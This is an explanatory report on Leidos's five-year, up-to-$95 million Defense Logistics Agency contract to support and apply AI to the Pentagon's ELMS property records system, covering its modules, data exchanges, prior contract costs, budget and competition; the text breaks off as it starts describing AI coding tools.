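# The $95 million Leidos contract to bring AI to the Pentagon's property management system

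## What the Defense Logistics Agency bought from Leidos

More than 50 US defense organizations use the web-based Enterprise Logistics Management System (ELMS) to keep their official records of the vehicles, weapons, computers, warehouse stock and other property they hold, including where it is and what it is worth. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys, stores and distributes supplies for the armed forces, administers the system for the Department of Defense (also called the Pentagon and, since 2025, the Department of War). On 22 October 2026 Leidos, the technology contractor that has supported ELMS for two decades, announced a new five-year DLA contract, worth up to $95 million, to continue that work. Leidos says it will use artificial intelligence in the work.

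The contract has one base year and four option years, which DLA can choose whether to order. If DLA orders all four, the work runs through August 2031 and the contract could pay up to $95 million, an average of $19 million a year. Leidos has not published how much each year is worth.

An August 2031 end date implies that the contract started around 1 September 2026, about seven weeks before it was announced. HigherGov's *SP470917D0018-SP470923F0062*, an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, lists 31 August 2026 as the latest possible end date for the previous Leidos order for the same system, so there would be no gap between the two. Leidos says it has supported ELMS and its predecessor for more than 21 years, or since about 2005.

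### The customer, the contractor and the system

The Defense Logistics Agency dates from 1961 and supplies the armed forces with everything from fuel to field rations. For fiscal year 2025 it reported $51.8 billion in revenue and $55.4 billion in obligations, money the government has legally committed to spend, with staff in more than 25 countries. ELMS is a small part of the agency's work. Its program office belongs to a unit called Logistics Catalog and Data Solutions, within the agency's information technology arm. The same unit manages the federal catalog of supply items, a hazardous materials system and a catalog of maps, according to ELMS Support, the system's help site. The program also has a sponsor higher up in the Pentagon, an equipment office under the Assistant Secretary of Defense responsible for sustainment and logistics. One of that office's concerns is making the department's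 property records acceptable to auditors.

Leidos has its headquarters in Reston, Virginia, employs about 50,000 people and reported revenue of about $17.2 billion for the fiscal year that ended on 2 January 2026. The contract's $19 million a year is roughly a tenth of one percent of that revenue. In April 2026, Leidos (2026) announced a five-year Army contract worth $869 million, about nine times the value of this one, for systems that use AI to help commanders make decisions. The company's ELMS staff work in Mechanicsburg, Pennsylvania. ELMS Support lists their duties as programming, implementation (bringing new organizations onto the system), training and the call center.

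Until May 2025, ELMS was called the Defense Property Accountability System (DPAS), and many audits and contract records still use the old name. The DPAS Program Management Office (2025) said the name changed because the system had grown beyond property accountability and organizations outside the Defense Department had begun to use it. The change request, DPAS Support's *DPAS SCR*, also lists as a benefit that outside users would get a system without the word "Defense" in its name.

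The Defense Logistics Agency divides ELMS into six modules, including property accountability, vehicle maintenance and a small arms registry. The number of users grew from 24,329 to 27,012 during fiscal year 2024, according to the agency's budget justification to Congress, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2025). Leidos says the system holds records for over 80 million items of government property, worth above $140 billion in total. The average is about $1,750 an item, which suggests that the system covers a very large number of ordinary items as well as expensive equipment.

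### Two terms from property accounting

ELMS is what the Pentagon calls an accountable property system of record, meaning its entries are an organization's official record of the property it must account for. A supply sergeant may keep a separate spreadsheet of the unit's radios, and it may even be more accurate, but when an auditor asks what the unit is supposed to have, the answer has to come from the system of record. Financial statements and investigations of lost property also start from that system, so a wrong entry there can affect both.

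Under a 2022 defense law, responsibility for managing and sustaining the F-35 fighter is moving from contractor-led arrangements to the military services. The government therefore needs its own baseline that auditors can test, and the Defense Logistics Agency says ELMS is now the official F-35 property system of record. As a result, the aircraft's existing logistics software, ALIS, has to conform to eight of the Pentagon's standard logistics transactions, the fixed message formats that Pentagon systems use to report events such as a shipment or a receipt.

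Government-furnished property is property the government owns and provides to a contractor for use on a contract, such as an Air Force test rig in a manufacturer's plant. It is hard to account for because the contractor holds it, the government is accountable for it, and both keep records. Contractors report this property in the Pentagon's shared online contracting environment. The Defense Logistics Agency is automating the exchange of data between that environment and the official property systems, citing long-standing audit weaknesses.

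Leidos's figure of 80 million refers to government property in general, and the company has not published how much of it contractors hold.

### Keeping records and making supply decisions

ELMS is where people record that a generator has arrived, that a truck has had its brakes replaced, or that a laptop has moved from one office to another. Improving the system may make those records faster to produce and easier to trust, and Leidos expects direct benefits for military readiness. The contract as announced does not put AI in charge of buying, shipping or routing supplies, though someone who read only the headline of Leidos's announcement, "Leidos bringing AI advances to Pentagon logistics system", could reasonably conclude that it does.

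The Materiel Management module covers inventory, requisitions (requests for supplies), contract management and the tracking of items in transit. An AI tool inside ELMS could therefore work with records of orders and shipments. It could help a clerk find an overdue requisition, for example, but Leidos has announced nothing that would give software the authority to decide what to order.

The Defense Logistics Agency's own purchasing runs mainly on different software, the Enterprise Business System, which its finance, procurement and order management staff use. The agency is moving that system to S/4HANA, a commercial business package from the German company SAP. The agency also used AI in supply planning well before this award. Reece (2025), in *AI to boost efficiency, optimize logistics support*, an article for the agency's news service, counted more than 55 models in production, testing or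 use, in areas such as forecasting demand and spotting supply chain risks. Those models are more likely than ELMS to influence what the military buys.

Leidos's online announcement adds to the confusion by linking its words about AI-driven automation to a different Leidos project, a partnership with the software company Rune Technologies. Leidos (2026) described that partnership in July as a way to help commanders anticipate what supplies their forces will need in contested areas, which is a use of AI for supply decisions. But the announcement gives Rune no role in the ELMS contract, and the link alone is weak evidence that Rune's software is part of it.

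### What Leidos has disclosed about the AI

Leidos says it will apply "AI-driven automation, cloud, and modern software development practices" to ELMS to "accelerate software delivery", "streamline processes" and support secure and reliable operation of the system. Two of these methods, cloud computing and modern development practices, need not involve AI. Cloud computing means running software on rented, shared data centers, and modern development practice usually means releasing small changes often, with automated tests before each one.

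It is also unclear whether the AI would run within the asset management system or help programmers build it. Leidos's announcement opens by saying that AI automation will speed up the system itself, which sounds like a change that property clerks would notice, such as software that fills in forms or flags two entries for the same forklift. If the AI is meant to speed up software delivery, it would help Leidos's programmers write and test code, and clerks would notice only more frequent updates. A tool that edits records could introduce errors into the official account of what the government owns, whereas code produced with a programmer's tool can be tested before release.

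AI for the programmers seems the more likely of the two to come first. Software delivery is the most specific purpose Leidos names, whereas "streamline processes" could refer to almost anything, from a help desk queue to a warehouse inventory. Programming is also already a large part of the company's work on ELMS.

Leidos gives few details about the AI and names no model or supplier, so identifying them requires guessing. OpenAI is an obvious candidate. *Leidos, OpenAI Partner To Deploy AI Across Federal Agencies* (Cheng, 2026) reported in January that the two companies planned to build OpenAI's technology into the core workflows of government customers, including those in defense. But Leidos has not connected that partnership with ELMS, and a system that holds military property records may face restrictions on which models it can use.

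Leidos also does not list the tasks the AI will perform. This is probably the most important gap, because "automation" covers both a program that suggests an entry for a clerk to approve and one that changes the record by itself. Leidos gives no performance targets either. It promises faster delivery without giving the current speed, so nobody outside the program could tell in 2031 whether it had kept that promise.

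The share of the money that will go to AI is also undisclosed, and the public figures don't allow even a rough estimate. It would be a mistake to call this a $95 million AI contract, because Leidos has long provided the programming, training and call center, and such work could account for most of the money. It is equally possible that AI tools will be part of all the work and have no separate price.

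### How far other sources support the announcement

Nearly everything public about the award comes from Leidos, the company that won it. Leidos (2026) also distributed the announcement through PR Newswire, a press release service, but the text is the same, so it doesn't confirm the award independently. By early December 2026, no DLA statement, contract notice or independent report of the award had turned up. That is no reason to doubt that the contract exists, since a listed company would be taking a foolish risk in inventing one, but its terms are known only as Leidos chose to present them.

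Other sources support some of the background. DLA itself gives the figure of more than 50 agencies and military services. HigherGov's *Defense Property Accountability System*, a summary of the program's budget line, confirms the long role of Leidos, describing the development work as running mainly through its contracts. Govly's *Leidos Awarded Administrative Delivery Order under Existing Contract*, an entry in another procurement database, records a small order of about $386,000 for DPAS administrative work from March through August 2026. Leidos was evidently on the job until the new contract seems to have begun.

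Leidos is the only source for the $95 million, the 80 million items and the $140 billion. The government's own help site, ELMS Support, has conflicting figures for the last two. It lists about 176,000 pieces of military equipment worth roughly $447 billion, plus 2 billion "General, Heritage and Software assets" worth over $43 billion. Those totals are undated and look old, since the same page advertises a security certification under a process the Pentagon replaced in 2014. The 2 billion may be an error, as it would make the average asset worth about $21.

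The gap in value, between $447 billion and $140 billion, is too large for an outdated web page alone to explain. The two totals most likely cover different classes of property, with only one including the most expensive military equipment, but neither Leidos nor DLA has published a breakdown that would show whether this is so.

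## How the system keeps track of military property

The totals that Leidos and the Defense Logistics Agency publish are sums of individual records. Clerks, mechanics and warehouse staff create and change those records in ELMS, and other computer systems add to them by sending messages. A wrong total usually starts with a small error, such as a mistyped serial number or a message that never arrived.

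### The six modules

A user's job determines what they can open in ELMS. Menus appear only after security staff have assigned a role and the user has completed the training for it.

The system began with its Property Accountability module. Property officers use it to maintain the property book, the official list of what a unit has to account for. For example, an officer adds a new laptop to the book, records who signed for it, schedules counts, and removes it when it goes to disposal. The module also calculates depreciation and produces entries for accounting systems.

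Mechanics and fleet managers use the Maintenance and Utilization module. A maintenance officer sets up a schedule, such as an oil change every six months, and creates work orders from it. Other users dispatch vehicles and record fuel and mileage.

Staff use Warehouse Management to record which shelf each item is on and to hand items out. A soldier who needs a helmet and body armor gets them through an "individual issue", a record that lists each piece and that the soldier signs. Staff also track shelf life and assemble kits whose contents have to stay together.

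The Materiel Management module is for offices that are responsible for stock that others store, which the Pentagon calls inventory control points. The spare parts an office manages could be in a military warehouse in one state and a contractor's plant in another. Its staff use the module to order and track parts and to tell a warehouse what to ship.

Force Systems Management records how many of each item a unit is authorized to have. If a company is authorized to have twelve trucks and its property book lists eleven, planners can see that it is one truck short.

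The sixth module is a registry that tracks small arms and light weapons by serial number, including while they are in transit. Its future is less certain than that of the other five because in 2022 the Office of the Secretary of Defense told the Army to abolish its small arms registries and use ordinary logistics transactions to answer inquiries instead. ELMS Support's *ELMS Release 2026.3.3* (2026) describes a lookup tool that follows from that order. Authorized outsiders can enter a serial number to see which agency owns the item and when it was last inventoried. The tool works for any item with a serial number, so it partly duplicates a separate weapons registry, but the Defense Logistics Agency still listed the registry as a module in September 2026.

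### A signal generator from receipt to disposal

Suppose an Air Force repair shop buys a signal generator, a bench instrument that produces radio signals for testing other equipment, for $40,000.

Before the generator can enter the records, its model needs a stock number in the catalog. The details listed under that number, such as the manufacturer's part number and any hazard, apply to every generator of that model, so a cataloger's mistake affects all of them. Warehouse staff must also manually assign each new stock number to their site before they can receive the item, according to a request for automation in ELMS Support's *System Change Requests*.

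When a generator arrives, a receiving clerk enters its serial number, cost, location and condition in a series of tabs, and can attach the contract and invoice. Some of the data may already be in ELMS because the system is linked to Wide Area Workflow, the Pentagon's tool for contractors' invoices and the government's acceptance of deliveries. The generator can also get a unique item identifier, a permanent code that distinguishes it from everything else the Pentagon owns, including another maker's product with the same serial number.

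Typing mistakes are the obvious risk at this stage, but the software has also introduced errors. ELMS Support's *ELMS Release 2025.4.1* fixed a fault that left an item listed under two serial numbers. *ELMS Release 2026.2.4* dealt with orders that stayed open after the goods had arrived, apparently because the receipt carried the wrong quantity. Someone who sees such an order could chase a delivery that has already arrived or buy the item again.

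The property officer then assigns the generator to a custodian, the person who signs for it. If it later moves to another bench, the record should show the new location, the new custodian or both. Some users can propose a transfer but not approve it. For example, ELMS Support's *Knowledge Base* says that when a custodian starts a transfer to a sub-custodian, it stays pending until a property officer completes it. Until then, nobody can do anything else with the record. The generator may already be on its new bench while the old custodian is still responsible for it on paper.

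Technicians record repairs in Maintenance and Utilization against a work order and note whether the instrument is fit for use. ELMS Support's *ELMS Release 2026.3.2* (2026) corrected a screen there that moved dates back for users in a different time zone, which put some due dates off by a day.

Physical counts give the shop a chance to catch such mistakes. A property officer generates an inventory for one custodian or location, and someone scans the items. ELMS then produces a reconciliation report listing items that were found, missing or in the wrong place, and a person has to resolve each discrepancy. If the generator is missing, a user marks it as a suspected loss, which blocks any transfer or disposal until someone updates the record. A scan can correct an item's location or condition, but it can't reveal that the clerk typed $4,000 instead of $40,000.

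The data that the accounting system receives about an item depends largely on the item's price. In August 2026 the Air Force's threshold for a capital asset, one whose cost it spreads over several years, became $10 million for equipment in its general fund. The threshold for Special Operations Command, the Missile Defense Agency and the F-35 program became $15 million. The $40,000 generator is therefore an ordinary expense. Its record must still be right so that the shop can find it, but the generator doesn't count toward the value of capital equipment on the balance sheet. Existing records don't update automatically, so ELMS Support tells users to change the capital code by hand for any item that falls between the old and new thresholds.

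A flight simulator that cost $20 million would be a capital asset. With a useful life of ten years and straight-line depreciation, it loses $2 million of book value a year. After six years, its accumulated depreciation is $12 million and its book value is $8 million. ELMS calculates this only after a user activates depreciation for the asset. Otherwise, the simulator would still be on the books at $20 million after six years, which is $12 million too high. When the simulator goes to another organization, ELMS generates entries that remove its original cost and accumulated depreciation from the sender's books, and it can write off the remaining $8 million where that applies.

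Some contractors manage government stock by running an inventory control point themselves. Until July 2026, ELMS generated no accounting entries when capital assets under that arrangement left the system or went to disposal, according to ELMS Support's *ELMS Release 2026.3.1* (2026). The same release made it possible to reverse a mistaken receipt or disposal, with the accounting updated to match.

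When the shop no longer needs the signal generator, it reports the item as excess and turns it in to the Defense Logistics Agency's disposal organization. ELMS can close the record automatically when that organization processes the turn-in. For stock in a warehouse, the owner may require two people to approve the disposal. Navy users reported in 2026 that material had passed both approvals and still appeared in the inventory. ELMS Support lists the remedy as a tighter rule on who may approve which kinds of items. This suggests that an approver without the right access could complete the step on screen without removing the stock from the inventory.

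### Sending the generator to a contractor

If the Air Force lends the generator to a manufacturer under contract to repair its radios, the generator becomes government-furnished property (GFP), and its record has to stay open while the manufacturer holds it.

The two sides exchange information through the GFP Module, the Pentagon's shared online tool for tracking such items. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Efforts to Remediate Financial Statement Material Weaknesses* (2025) describes how the exchange should work. The owner's property system records the shipment and notifies the contractor. The contractor checks the delivery and confirms receipt in the GFP Module. The module then sends an acknowledgment to the owner's system, which closes the in-transit entry and shows the item in the contractor's custody.

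The military services used seven property systems for such items in fiscal year 2024, and ELMS, under its old name, was the only one with a direct connection to the GFP Module. But Materiel Management could not mark an item as on loan through the GFP Module until the release of 28 August 2026, which added an exchange called "Handshake 1". ELMS now sends a shipment message (format 856S). Once the contractor has the item, the GFP Module returns a receipt message (format 527R), and ELMS records the item as on loan only after that message arrives.

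Suppose the shop ships the generator on 1 June and it arrives on 4 June. If every message gets through, ELMS lists the generator as in transit for three days and then as on loan. If the receipt message from the GFP Module is lost, ELMS still lists the generator in September as in transit, even though it is in the plant and the contractor's entry is correct.

ELMS would show the same status whether the contractor forgot to confirm the delivery, the shipment message never reached the GFP Module, or someone stole the crate on the way. Someone has to check the GFP Module or call the contractor to find out which happened. Materiel Management also lets a user close an in-transit entry by hand, which corrects the record if the generator arrived but hides the loss if it never did.

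A missing receipt can also distort the accounts when an organization transfers property permanently. Since August 2026, when a capital asset leaves Materiel Management by shipment, ELMS has generated the sender's transfer-out entries only after the in-transit entry closes. If someone hands the asset over in person, ELMS generates them immediately. Waiting for confirmation of a shipment is sensible because otherwise an asset could leave one organization's books before anyone knew it had reached another's. But if the recipient has already recorded the $20 million simulator and its receipt message fails to arrive, both organizations will report owning it. Neither organization will report owning the simulator if a user closes the in-transit entry manually and the recipient never records it.

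When a report that a contractor has lost an item reaches ELMS as an inventory decrease message and matches a record in Property Accountability, the system now opens a pending removal with the reason "GFP Property Loss". A user can then take the item off the property book even though it is still listed as on loan. Before August 2026, the loan status blocked that step, and removing the item typically required a script, a small program that changes the data directly. The block was meant to stop users from disposing of equipment that a contractor was still using, such as a generator, but it also kept equipment on the books after it was known to be lost.

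### Shared definitions and message formats

These exchanges work only if both systems use each field the same way. The DoD Inspector General notes that the official record must include an item's location, condition and financial information. If one system leaves the condition field blank, the receiving system cannot show whether a generator works.

Two systems can have the same field and still record different values in it. ELMS Support's *ELMS Release 2025.2.5* describes such a mismatch in item costs. ELMS stored the moving average cost, which is the average price of all units in stock, while contractors reported the latest acquisition cost, which is the price of the most recent purchase. If a warehouse buys ten identical parts at $100 each and later ten more at $140, the twenty parts are worth $2,400 at the average cost of $120 and $2,800 at the latest cost. The two reports differ by $400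 even though nobody has lost a part or made a typing error. ELMS now stores the latest acquisition cost, so that staff can compare its figures with the contractors' before sending them to the accounting system.

The Pentagon uses the Defense Logistics Management Standards for these messages. The standards are a family of formats with a number for each kind of event, such as 856S and 527R. Other formats are used to report a change in stock or to request an item's release from a warehouse. The standards replace older formats that, according to the Defense Logistics Agency, could not handle new requirements.

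Systems send these messages through a central hub, the Defense Automatic Addressing System. Ten systems that all exchange data need only ten links to the hub, instead of the 45 needed to connect every pair directly. A standard format allows messages to be delivered and read, but their content still depends on whoever entered it. The hub cannot supply a missing serial number or detect that a sender entered the wrong location.

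When a message fails a check, ELMS suspends it. One fault in 2026 caused about 8,000 database errors while ELMS was processing messages that compare stock balances. The errors came from items whose serial number appeared twice, once with a quantity of one on hand and once with a quantity of zero in transit. The second line was harmless, but ELMS treated it as a conflict. ELMS now ignores that line. Another change, in ELMS Support's *ELMS Release 2026.1.3*, lets users fill in serial numbers missing from incoming messages. This preserves useful data, but users can enter the wrong number.

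The standards also change, and every system has to be updated to match. In February 2026 the Defense Logistics Agency approved two additions to the catalog data format to make it easier to audit stock that contractors manage. ELMS's database could not store the added data until the release of 7 August. In that release, ELMS also adopted new codes for two actions in the daily message that warehouses use to report their balances, changing "Z" to "EO" and "24" to "AN". Users would notice no difference, according to the release notes, though they might well have noticed one if the hub had switched to the new codes and ELMS had not.

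### How a change reaches the software

Users report faults in ELMS by opening a help ticket. If they want a new feature, they have to submit a system change request, which takes longer because other organizations share the software and may not want the same feature.

ELMS Support's *Configuration Control Board* describes how users request changes to the system. The user fills in a form describing the problem, a proposed solution and the benefits, and the organization's representative on the board signs it. Specialists called user advocates analyze the request. If they approve it, a registrar gives it a number and passes it to the developers. The board, on which each major user of ELMS has one vote, then ranks the open requests, and the program schedules the work in that order. Board members can also help test a new version before its release.

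The arrangement makes it hard for one organization to change a form that fifty others rely on, but it can also delay good ideas for a long time. DPAS Support's *System Change Requests* includes a proposal to let users search for an item by its former identification number. The proposal has a comment from February 2015 and was still marked "new" on a list that includes work finished in September 2021. It may be a leftover duplicate, since the comment points to an earlier request for the same thing.

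The developers have fulfilled other requests on that list. For example, an Air Force user asked for a way to attach a purchase document to all 450 items it covered at once, instead of opening each record, and the developers added one. The release of 28 August 2026 added a similar function for documents in the warehouse module, so an improvement in one part of ELMS does not automatically reach the others.

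That August release, number 2026.3.3, is typical of the work. Besides adding the loan exchange and the serial number lookup, it lets warehouse clerks prepare a service member's gear at several warehouses before the member arrives. Previously a member could have only one open issue across a whole group of warehouses, so clerks often started the paperwork when the member was already at the counter. The new function is off unless an organization asks for it. The release also fixed faults users had reported, including an error when editing fuel records and a failing contract check.

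Releases came out every three weeks that summer, on 17 July, 7 August, 28 August and 18 September. Smaller patches address urgent problems. On 9 July, the login screen kept refreshing and users could not get past it. ELMS Support's *ELMS Release 2026.2.5.3* (2026) records that the developers went back to an older version of the login software. The three-week interval gives outsiders a rough baseline for judging Leidos's promise of faster delivery. A better measure is probably how long a request waits before it gets into a release, which the release calendar does not show.

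Some of the administration around ELMS is still manual. The program office kept the board's membership list in Microsoft Word, for example, and auditors reviewed it when they examined the system's controls. In October 2025 Leidos proposed moving the list into ELMS, which could keep a history of changes, according to ELMS Support's *ELMS CCB Member Tracking Tool* (2025).

### From DPAS to ELMS, and the move to the cloud

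DPAS grew beyond property books in stages. In 2010 it gained functions for military equipment and government-furnished property, and in 2011 it expanded its maintenance functions. By 2013 the control board was discussing a warehouse module.

Leidos proposed the system's new name in an ordinary change request on 4 October 2024, according to DPAS Support's *DPAS Rebranding to ELMS* (2024). The DPAS Program Management Office scheduled the main change for 16 May 2025, and the following release replaced the old name in Materiel Management. The renamed system seems to run on the same code, since release notes from August 2026 still mention software components with "Dpas" in their names.

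The system has since continued to expand beyond the Defense Department's own units. The August 2026 release set up user roles for the Law Enforcement Support Office, the part of the Defense Logistics Agency that passes surplus military equipment to police forces. So far, these roles exist only in the training version.

It is unclear how far ELMS has moved to the cloud. Leidos lists cloud technology among the things it will use to modernize the system, which suggests that some of the move is still ahead. People have long used ELMS through a web browser, but its servers could be in a commercial cloud or a government data center. The notes for the releases of 17 July, 7 August and 28 August 2026 record no change of hosting. They do describe an upgrade of some components to .NET 10, a newer version of the Microsoft platform on which ELMS runs, but this was necessary wherever the servers are,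 because Microsoft was ending support for .NET 8 in November 2026.

Some copies of ELMS run without a connection to the main system, presumably for units that lack a dependable network. In DPAS Support's *ELMS Synchronization of Disconnected Environments* (2025), Leidos wrote that these copies had no reliable way to exchange data with the main system, and proposed a central data store to connect them. Moving the main system to the cloud would not solve this by itself. If a mechanic fixed a truck and correctly recorded the repair on a disconnected copy, headquarters would still see the truck listed as broken.

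## What the contract pays for, year by year

The $95 million, which Leidos calls the "total potential contract value", is a maximum because DLA has committed only to the base year. The contract already sets the terms of the four option years, and Leidos has to do the work if DLA orders it.

If each year cost $19 million, the average, and DLA ordered only the base year and one option year, Leidos would receive $38 million and DLA would never owe the other $57 million. Before ordering an option year, contracting officers generally have to confirm that money is available and that the option is still the best way to meet the need. The $95 million maximum can also rise if DLA and Leidos amend the contract to add work.

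Obligations are the part of a contract's potential value that the government has committed to spend. Without an official record of the new contract, its first obligation, pricing method and number of bidders are unknown. The Pentagon normally withholds contract data from public databases for 90 days, so a contract signed around the start of September would appear around the end of November at the earliest.

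If DLA initially obligates about the same share of the Leidos contract as it did for two other five-year orders, its first obligation would be between $15 million and $18 million. In December 2025 DLA hired General Dynamics Information Technology to maintain and modernize a medical logistics system for up to $60.2 million, and obligated about $9.8 million, or 16 percent, at the start. For a much smaller order with Peraton, the share was 19 percent. Both percentages are based on figures in HigherGov.

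### What the previous order cost

Leidos's previous order for the system ran from September 2023 through August 2026. Leidos billed $19.5 million for 2024, and DLA had obligated $55.4 million by November 2025. That month HigherGov, which copies federal contract data, listed the order's potential value as $158.8 million, or almost $53 million a year. The new contract looks like a cut of nearly two-thirds only when compared with that annual figure, which is far more than Leidos billed for 2024.

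| Measure | Average per year |
|---|---|
| New contract: maximum over five years | $19.0 million |
| 2023 order: amount billed for 2024 | $19.5 million |
| 2023 order: obligations by November 2025, spread over three years | $18.5 million |
| 2023 order: maximum over three years | $52.9 million |

The 2024 bill covered 186,263.5 hours at an average of about $105 an hour. That rate has to cover benefits, overhead and profit as well as wages. The hours are equivalent to 89.5 people working full-time at 2,080 hours a year, though more people may have worked on the system part-time. HigherGov estimates 294 full-time workers for the order, more than three times as many, probably because it calculates from the maximum value.

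DLA had obligated $41.2 million by January 2025, apparently for the first two years, an average of $20.6 million a year. It had added about $14.2 million by November, during the third year, and may have added more before the order ended.

The old maximum is doubtful. It rose from $116.8 million at the time of the award to $144.6 million in January 2025 and $158.8 million that November. The last increase almost exactly equals the $14.2 million that DLA obligated over the same months. DLA may have bought that much extra work, or someone may have added the price of the third year to a maximum that already included it. Errors in this data field can be enormous. For another Leidos contract, to run the Pentagon's civilian personnel system, HigherGov lists orders with a potential value of $67.5 billion under a ceiling of $2.9 billion. Even the original $116.8 million for the property system averaged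 $39 million a year, about twice what Leidos billed.

A small business called Object CTalk held a separate order for the same system over the same three years. It was worth up to $18.3 million, and DLA had obligated $12.1 million of it by April 2026, according to HigherGov. The Leidos order is labeled "PRIME" and the Object CTalk order "CTA", which probably stands for contractor team arrangement, in which companies bid together. If the new contract includes Object CTalk's share, the $95 million also has to cover work that used to cost DLA about $4 million a year. If it doesn't, DLA will spend money on ELMS beyond the Leidos contract.

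### Why the new maximum is lower

The most likely explanation is that DLA set the old maximum far above what it needed. It had used only about a third of the total by November 2025, with nine months left.

Some spare room makes sense because the organizations that use the system can pay for changes, and DLA can't know in advance what they will ask for. In July 2021, DLA added work to an earlier Leidos order to have the company set up the system for the Air Force Security Forces Center and train its staff, according to SAM Daily's *DPAS Support* (2021), a copy of a government notice. A month later, DLA bought a search function that the Marine Corps wanted as evidence for its auditors, along with more help for the F-35 program office, according to another SAM Daily notice. That December, the Air Force needed changes to get correct financial data into its supply transactions and to automate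 its readiness reports, according to SAM Daily.

These additions were fairly small. HigherGov's *DPAS Support* (2022) puts the total at $1.34 million for a group that included several Air Force changes and bringing the Army's drone program office onto the system. Dozens of such requests would not have filled the $103 million of unused room in the 2023 order. DLA must have either allowed for something much bigger, such as a whole military service moving its records to the system, or recorded the maximum incorrectly.

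The new $95 million contract may also cover less work than the 2023 order if DLA plans to buy more changes to the system through separate orders. It has sometimes done this before, including for the Air Force in December 2022, according to HigherGov's *DPAS Air Force SCRs Support* (2022). Leidos has not published a task list that would confirm whether the new contract covers less.

DLA and Leidos may instead expect automation to save money. The new yearly average is only 3 percent below the 2024 bill, but wages rise over time. If costs per hour grow by 3 percent a year, the 186,000 hours that Leidos billed for 2024 would cost about $22 million in 2028. DLA would get about 161,000 hours for $19 million, or 13 percent fewer. AI tools could make up that difference, but so could dropping a task or accepting a smaller profit. The price alone is weak evidence of expected large savings from AI.

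The figures fit the view that DLA is mainly buying continued support, with AI added. A large AI project should have pushed the price well above the 2024 bill, unless DLA cut much of the existing support.

### The budget for new features

The system has its own line in the Pentagon's research and development budget. According to the Defense Logistics Agency, the line began with $2.2 million in fiscal 2017, followed by $2.8 million in 2018 and $1.7 million in 2019. The agency requested $3.7 million for 2020. HigherGov reports a request of $3.0 million for fiscal 2026, about 16 percent of the new contract's average annual value.

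In a March 2019 budget document, the Defense Logistics Agency told Congress what this money would buy. One project was to add functions for the Air Force that would calculate how much equipment each unit should have, compare that with what it had, and list the items to order. Another was to generate accounting entries for equipment in the warehouse part of the system, as the property book part already did. The agency also wanted to fix problems that the Pentagon's first full audit would find, but wrote that "it is difficult to specifically state what these capabilities may be".

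Leidos did the 2018 and 2019 development under a cost-plus-incentive-fee arrangement, in which the government pays the contractor's allowable costs plus a fee that shrinks if costs exceed a target. The agency planned to pay a fixed price for the next version and had not yet named a contractor.

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA)'s *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025) lists a $3.0 million request for the system in a category for improving systems already in use. That was not enough for a major rebuild, although DLA made the request more than a year before the new contract began. The use of AI may not depend on this money. For example, if Leidos's programmers use AI tools to fix faults, DLA can pay for that as ordinary support.

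### How Leidos won the earlier order

DLA awarded the 2023 order through J6 Enterprise Technology Services (JETS), its umbrella contract for information technology. Companies first compete for a place on JETS, which doesn't guarantee any work. Those that win one can then compete for each order. Edwards (2016) reported in the trade publication GovConWire that 142 companies had won places and could compete for up to $6 billion of work over eight years.

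HigherGov lists 117 bids for the Leidos order, but the number almost certainly comes from the competition for places on JETS rather than for the order itself. Object CTalk's order has the same 117 bids. Federal Compass, another commercial database, lists 117 offers for each of the JETS contracts held by CACI, a technology company, and TekSynap, a smaller contractor.

The pattern repeats under the successor, JETS 2.0. DLA received 259 offers for places on it and chose 85 companies, including Leidos (Edwards, 2024). HigherGov lists the same number, 259, as the bids for both General Dynamics's order and Peraton's, which is worth only $1.3 million. The number of companies that bid for Leidos's 2023 order is therefore unknown. DLA opened that order to competition among JETS companies, but Leidos could have been the only bidder.

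The notices from 2021 and 2022 are about an order that Leidos had held since 2020, so TekSynap, a rival, can have had only part of the work. HigherGov is therefore misleading at best when it also suggests that the 2023 order continued one held by TekSynap, which would mean that Leidos had taken the work from it.

The new contract is probably an order under JETS 2.0, because DLA's period for placing orders under the original JETS ended on 3 January 2025, according to HigherGov's *Defense Logistics Agency J6 Enterprise Technology Services (DLA JETS)*. However, DLA used the old contract for the small administrative order that Govly lists for March 2026, so this is not certain. The first term of JETS 2.0 ends in October 2029, almost two years before the ELMS work would end, but that doesn't necessarily rule out JETS 2.0, since the General Dynamics order can run until December 2030.

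The pricing method will affect who benefits if AI reduces the work. The 2023 order had a fixed price, so Leidos received an agreed amount whatever its costs were. Under another fixed-price order, Leidos would keep any savings during the contract, and DLA would gain only if it had negotiated a lower price beforehand. If DLA reimbursed Leidos's costs, DLA's bills would fall as the hours fell, but Leidos would have less reason to reduce the hours. JETS 2.0 allows both methods, according to TekSynap's *DLA JETS 2.0*.

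### Keeping the same supplier for two decades

DLA has good reasons to stay with Leidos. The company's programmers have spent years adding functions for particular customers, such as those the Air Force and Marine Corps requested in 2021. A new contractor would have to learn how those functions work before it could safely change the code around them. DLA would probably also have to pay both companies during the handover, and a mistake could disrupt the records of more than 50 organizations.

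The same knowledge makes Leidos hard to replace, which weakens DLA's position in price negotiations. A rival has to include the cost of learning the system in its bid, while Leidos can charge somewhat more than the work costs and still be cheaper. Other companies may decide that preparing a bid isn't worth the expense. The nine-and-a-half-year contract for the Pentagon's civilian personnel system was open to any qualified company, and HigherGov lists one bid. Because that was a stand-alone contract, this figure should be the actual number of bids.

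Requirements can favor the existing supplier even when they are reasonable. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on disputes over federal contracts, rejected a protest over support for another Pentagon system, the accounting software of the Defense Agencies Initiative. Information Technology Strategies had argued that DLA's staffing requirements unfairly favored CACI, the existing supplier. The GAO disagreed because DLA had explained why it needed staff with those qualifications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Logistics Agency Can Advance Software App Procurement* (2026). DLA could make a similar case for wanting people who already know ELMS, most of whom probably work for Leidos.

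Ending the contract would also hurt Leidos much less than DLA. Leidos takes in $19 million roughly every ten hours, so the loss would barely affect its finances, while DLA would immediately need someone else to run the system. DLA can end the contract after any year, but that gives it little bargaining power unless another company is ready to take over. Object CTalk may know enough of the system to help a successor, but its order was about a ninth the size of Leidos's, so it would probably need a much larger partner to take over the work itself.

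## How AI can speed up the software work

Faster software delivery is the first result Leidos promises from its AI-driven automation, cloud and modern development practices. For ELMS, delivery includes writing code and all the other steps between a user's request and a release that clerks can use.

Programmers use AI in two main ways. A coding assistant answers questions and suggests code while a programmer types. A coding agent works through a whole task by searching the files, editing them, running the program, reading the error messages and trying again. Leidos has not announced which kind its ELMS programmers will use.

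### From a request to working code

One request on the ELMS list is to stop making warehouse staff assign each new stock number to their site by hand. Suppose the control board ranks it near the top and a Leidos programmer picks it up.

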